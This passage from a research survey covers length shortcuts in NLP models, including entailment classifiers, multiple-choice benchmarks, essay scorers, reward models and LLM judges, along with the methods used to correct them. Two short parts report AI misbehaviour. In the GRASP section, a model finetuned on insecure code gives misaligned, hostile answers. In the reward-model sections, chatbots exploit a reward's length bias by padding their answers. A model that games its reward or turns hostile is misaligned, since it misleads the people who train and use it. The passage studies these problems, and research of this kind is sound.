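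The results may not carry over to full finetuning. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on a frozen encoder, which still represented length. IRM only reduced the final layer's use of it. If all the weights were trained, the model might fit every training example with near-total confidence. Its loss and the IRM penalty would then be close to zero in each environment, even if the model relied on length. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that IRM can behave differently in large models and leave full finetuning for future work.

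### Reweighting the training examples

Product of experts is a training method that multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a bias-only model and rescales the result. The bias-only model receives only the suspected cues, such as whether the hypothesis is much longer than the premise. At test time, the main model is used alone.

Suppose the bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability of 95% and the main model assigns it 50%. The combined probability is 95%, so the example gives the main model little training signal. If the bias-only model assigns the correct label only 5%, the combined probability is 5%, and the training signal is 19 times as strong. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that break the pattern, and it learns very little if there are none.

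Ravuru and Srivastava tried to remove shortcuts, including one based on hypothesis length, from models finetuned on MNLI. A version of their method with additional weighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. But the HANS gains don't show that the models stopped using length, because the length cue was a hypothesis much longer than its premise, and HANS hypotheses are generally shorter than their premises.

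Other methods did worse on entailment. Retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups lowered its MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. Erasing the suspected cues from its internal representations lowered accuracy by about 15 points. But retraining the final layer was the best method for detecting toxic comments, so a method that works on one task may fail on another.

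Group-robust training puts examples into groups and minimises the loss on the group where the model does worst. For length, the groups could be short "true", long "true", short "false" and long "false" pairs. The method works only if every group has some examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group-robust training generally corrected models better than retraining the final layer, probably because it can change all the weights. That study didn't test length, and its training sets had only about 800 to 1,200 examples.

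Even successful reweighting may leave the length cue in the encoder. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that the encoder can still represent a spurious feature after the final classifier has become more robust. A remaining length feature may do no harm at first, but the shortcut could easily return if someone finetuned the model again on skewed data.

### Can examples in the prompt undo finetuning?

Schoch and Ji finetuned models on length-skewed examples, then put 16 solved examples before each test question. They report results for Llama 3 on HANS, PAWS-X and WNLI. Random examples counteracted the length bias on all three datasets. Examples with the opposite skew to the finetuning data gave the model the opposite bias. For instance, a model finetuned on short "true" pairs and long "false" ones became better at recognising long "true" pairs and short "false" ones.

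Schoch and Ji call the effect of random examples "unlearning", but a prompt doesn't change any weights, so the bias should return once the examples are removed. The experiment does show that a short prompt can outweigh the effect of 200 finetuning examples on the model's answers. Schoch and Ji suggest that the model may have learned the task in pretraining and that the examples in the prompt bring out this knowledge, but they say the question needs further study.

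The length of the whole prompt might instead explain the reduced bias. Sixteen random PAWS-X examples add about 900 tokens to an input that would otherwise have about 60. The model had seen nothing like this in finetuning, so almost any long prompt might have weakened what it learned there. Researchers could check by using 16 examples from an unrelated task. If those also reduced the bias, the lengths of the individual PAWS-X examples would not be the reason.

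A successfully repaired model should have similar accuracy at every length and be about as accurate overall as a model finetuned on random examples. The second condition is needed because a model that guessed would also have similar accuracy at every length. The WNLI result adds little because each length bin contains so few examples. On HANS, finetuning on random examples could correct the bias whether the model had learned to rely on length or on templates, so a correction wouldn't show which one it had used.

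This method is easy to try, but it makes every input much longer. Random examples help only if their source has no length cue of its own. Schoch and Ji recommend balanced examples over ones with the opposite skew.

### Further finetuning on a few new examples

Further training might give a more lasting repair. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took two older models trained on MNLI and trained them further on small samples from the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. They reasoned that if a few examples fixed the problem, it probably came from a gap in the training data rather than a limit of the model.

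Further training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's accuracy gap for added negation and reduced word overlap. But further training helped neither model much on the length mismatch test, which pads the premise.

This result doesn't show that length shortcuts are unusually hard to remove, because the test doesn't target a learned link between length and label. MNLI premises are about equally long under every label. ESIM also had little accuracy to recover, since the padding had lowered it by only 2.5 points. A better test would take a model finetuned on length-skewed data and train it further on pairs that break the pattern. Such training may remove the shortcut, since adding HANS examples to the training data almost eliminated BERT's errors on HANS.

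The new examples can also introduce a new shortcut. On a stress test about numbers, training on 100 examples closed ESIM's gap completely but substantially lowered its accuracy on MNLI. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could solve more than 80% of that test, so the model had probably learned something like those rules instead of arithmetic. A repair set containing only short "false" pairs and long "true" pairs could similarly teach a model the reversed length rule, as Schoch and Ji's prompts did. Including both short and long pairs for each label would be safer.

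### Finding the cue without knowing what it is

Most of these repairs require someone to suspect length first. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK automates this step. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program. On MNLI, the model proposed 625 patterns. UNMASK then removed duplicates and faulty programs, ran statistical tests on two separate parts of the data, and kept ten patterns, including the one for long hypotheses. Length is an easy cue for this method to capture because a program can count words.

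Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the cue in the weights instead. Their method, GRASP, first finetunes a model normally with LoRA. For each weight matrix, it then finds the single direction that accounts for most of the change, written as $uv^\top$, where *u* and *v* are vectors of length 1. It discards the finetuned weights and starts again, this time removing that direction from every gradient *g*:

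$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top \rangle\, uv^\top$$

The model keeps what it learned along this direction in pretraining but can't easily add to it. The method assumes that the spurious feature pushes the weights consistently in one direction, and more strongly than the task does. It also assumes that the task is complex enough to spread its effect over many directions.

In one experiment, finetuning a model on insecure code made 4.0% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. GRASP reduced this share to zero and kept 98% of the model's performance on the coding task. In another, finetuning on mostly right-leaning financial advice made a model's answers on other political topics more right-leaning, and GRASP more than halved this shift.

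Gilligan-Lee and colleagues didn't test GRASP on length. A length cue might well push the weights in one consistent direction, but so might the task when the only possible answers are "true" and "false". GRASP could then remove some of the model's ability to judge meaning, either along with the length shortcut or instead of it.

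## Do models trained to judge answers favour long ones?

Many models trained to judge answers favour long answers, although several recent ones instead mark correct answers down for being long. A preference for length is harder to call a shortcut here than in entailment, because people often have good reason to want a fuller answer.

### Picking an ending or an option

In the ROC story cloze, the story-ending task that Schoch and Ji mention, the longer of the two endings is right more than half the time. *Tackling the Biases in the Story Cloze* (Sharma, Allen and Bakhshandeh, 2018) lists word count among the stylistic differences between right and wrong endings. It cites a classifier that chose the right ending 72.4% of the time without the story as input, compared with 50% for guessing, and notes that Cai and colleagues got similar results in 2017. That classifier also used patterns of words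 and characters, so length alone would probably give much lower accuracy.

Multiple-choice exams have the same problem. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), the correct option was originally the longest in over 55% of questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Lengthening 136 wrong options reduced this to 43.2%. Always choosing the longest option would still beat guessing by at least 18 percentage points, although, as the paper points out, it would now fail more often than it succeeds. Some newer benchmarks, such as *EgoTools* (2026), compare the length of the correct answer with the lengths of the wrong ones in every question.

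In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use this cue by having GPT-4o lengthen options without adding hints. For example, "Paris" became "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a large exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Original options | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
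| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 85.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

The smallest model changed its answers the most. But length may not fully explain the changes, because a single long option also stands out from the others. A simple preference for long options wouldn't explain why models tended to choose the right option when Zhao and colleagues lengthened all the wrong ones, leaving the right one the shortest.

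More recently, *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 306 questions about medical images in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the rest, and edited the options to remove the difference. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points. Models chose the edited wrong option 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often, so the edited option drew answers from both the correct option and the other wrong ones. The added detail may also have made the edited option more plausible. The questions were selected because they had this cue, so the effect on a whole exam would be smaller.

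*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) looks for a preference for long answers inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. On 200 questions with a short correct option and a long wrong one, the early layers showed no consistent preference for the long option. A lasting preference for it began at layer 14, and the model typically settled on an answer later, at layer 24.

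### Essay scoring

Longer school essays tend to get higher marks from human graders. In *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, Jeon and Strube (2021) found an average correlation of 0.70 between length and score in ASAP, a standard collection of American school essays, and 0.59 in essays from the TOEFL English test.

Jeon and Strube then made essay length easier for a simple neural network to use. The network normally averages its outputs over all the words in an essay, which hides how many there are. They instead divided the sum of the outputs by the average essay length for the topic, so short essays produced smaller values. On ASAP, agreement with human graders rose from 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as the 0.764 achieved by more complicated neural systems. Accuracy on TOEFL barely changed.

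Jeon and Strube suggest that the earlier systems may also have relied on length. Their results by topic make this less convincing. About 70% of the total gain came from the only one of the eight topics with a rather low correlation between length and score. Agreement on that topic rose from 0.536 to 0.706. The change also made almost no difference with XLNet, a stronger, pretrained model, which evidently didn't need it.

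### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model gives an answer a score that is meant to reflect how much people would like it. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the usual loss is

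$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,\,y^+) - R(x,\,y^-))}}$$

where *R* is the score. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so a reward model is a supervised classifier of text pairs, much like a paraphrase model.

Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the model has learned nothing else. The loss is lowest when the longer answer leads by

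$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.41$$

This lowers the average loss only from 0.69 to 0.67, but nothing in the formula discourages the model from taking even a small gain.

### How much of the reward came from length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined whether reward models favour long answers, using three datasets. WebGPT contains human preferences between answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

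| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the reward hardly rose among answers of similar length, so nearly all the gain came from writing longer ones. This method attributes any benefit of a longer answer to length, even when the benefit comes from useful information that wouldn't fit in a shorter one.

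The WebGPT reward model relied on length far more than its data justified. The longer answer was preferred in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy examples in which the longer answer was preferred strongly influenced training.

Even a slight bias towards long answers in a reward can change how a chatbot trained on it responds to every prompt, because the chatbot writes its own answers and can make them all longer. An entailment model with a length shortcut can't change the pairs it receives, so it makes mistakes only where length is misleading.

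Singhal and colleagues also trained the chatbot with a reward based only on length. Simulated human judges preferred its answers over the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, nearly the same as with the learned reward (58% and 63%). When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, it won only 48% and 52% of the time, although these answers were longer. The judges therefore weren't simply choosing the longer text, and training for length must have changed something else about the answers too.

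### Corrections can overshoot

One way to reduce length bias is to balance the training pairs so that the preferred answer is shorter as often as it is longer. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between reward and length but lowered the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. It worked better to add pairs in which a poor answer to the question is preferred to a good answer to a different question, which reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy.

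Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length from their training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five models on school mathematics. Each model compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The last column shows the results after a correction.

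| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were of similar length, but it usually preferred a padded solution to an unpadded one. The other four did worse when the correct solution was padded. A language model wrote the padding, so some of the padded solutions may have been harder to follow.

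The correction supports length as the main cause. Fein and colleagues found the direction *p* in the model's final layer that best separates padded from concise answers. They then removed it from each internal representation *h*:

$$h \leftarrow h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

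A correction for length bias can also look successful on the wrong measure. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published method that adjusts rewards for their overall trend with length. Across a set of general instructions, the method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But after the correction, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers when comparing answers to the same prompt, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias. The same-prompt measure is the one that matters, because a chatbot in training learns from comparisons between its answers to the same prompt.

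Subtracting a penalty for every token had a different side effect. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way, its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average. Its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty didn't cause these changes. This may be partly because expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound certain.

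### Language models as judges

Researchers also prompt ordinary language models to compare answers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four such judges pairs of summaries of 200 science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. The researchers then had the summarising models rewrite the summaries until nearly every one was about 10% as long as its article, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

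The drop doesn't measure bias alone, because the original winners were 13 or 14 words longer on average. That is enough to include another fact from the article, and a judge could reasonably prefer a summary that includes it. Zarei and colleagues didn't compare the verdicts with human preferences.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, came closer to isolating length by using 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the same five, on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot answers, and reported the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict.

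| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) | Correlation on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Soumik concludes that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers concise answers, but a judge with no preference could easily get Claude's score of −0.12 by chance on 50 pairs. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be easily explained by chance.

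Norman and colleagues conclude that the preference for length is now very small, since none of their 21 judges had a correlation above 0.011. Both results could be right. MT-Bench answers differ in many ways, so length may rarely determine which one a judge prefers, whereas Soumik's pairs give a judge little besides length to compare.

Even so, the MT-Bench correlations are surprisingly low. With the benchmark's 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce values of around 0.02. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and if they swapped the answers without reversing the sign of the length difference, a real preference for length would have cancelled out. This explanation is only a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the near-zero figures as settled.

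### When people prefer the longer answer too

A preference label records which answer somebody chose, so it depends on how much detail readers like, whereas whether a hypothesis follows from its premise does not. If people generally like longer answers, length will predict their choices in new data as well, and a reward model that ignored length would be less accurate.

A preference for long answers isn't necessarily a good guide to quality. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (2020) found that text length affected even highly trained essay graders, beyond what the writers' language proficiency explained. Researchers disagree about whether this is a bias or whether writing at length is part of writing well.

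As with entailment of longer hypotheses, it matters whether the extra words add information or are padding. Besides the expanded answers, Soumik tested 25 pairs in which one answer was cut short, and all five judges preferred the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. A correction that made judges ignore length could weaken this sensible preference if it also removed information about completeness.

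Soumik's assumption that an ideal judge would call the expanded pairs a tie is less certain, because an answer nearly three times as long may explain the same point more clearly, and some readers would prefer it. Soumik compared human and model preferences for formatting on 30 pairs with the same content. Two human annotators preferred the version with headings and lists 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A similar comparison for length would show how far people share the judges' preference for longer answers.
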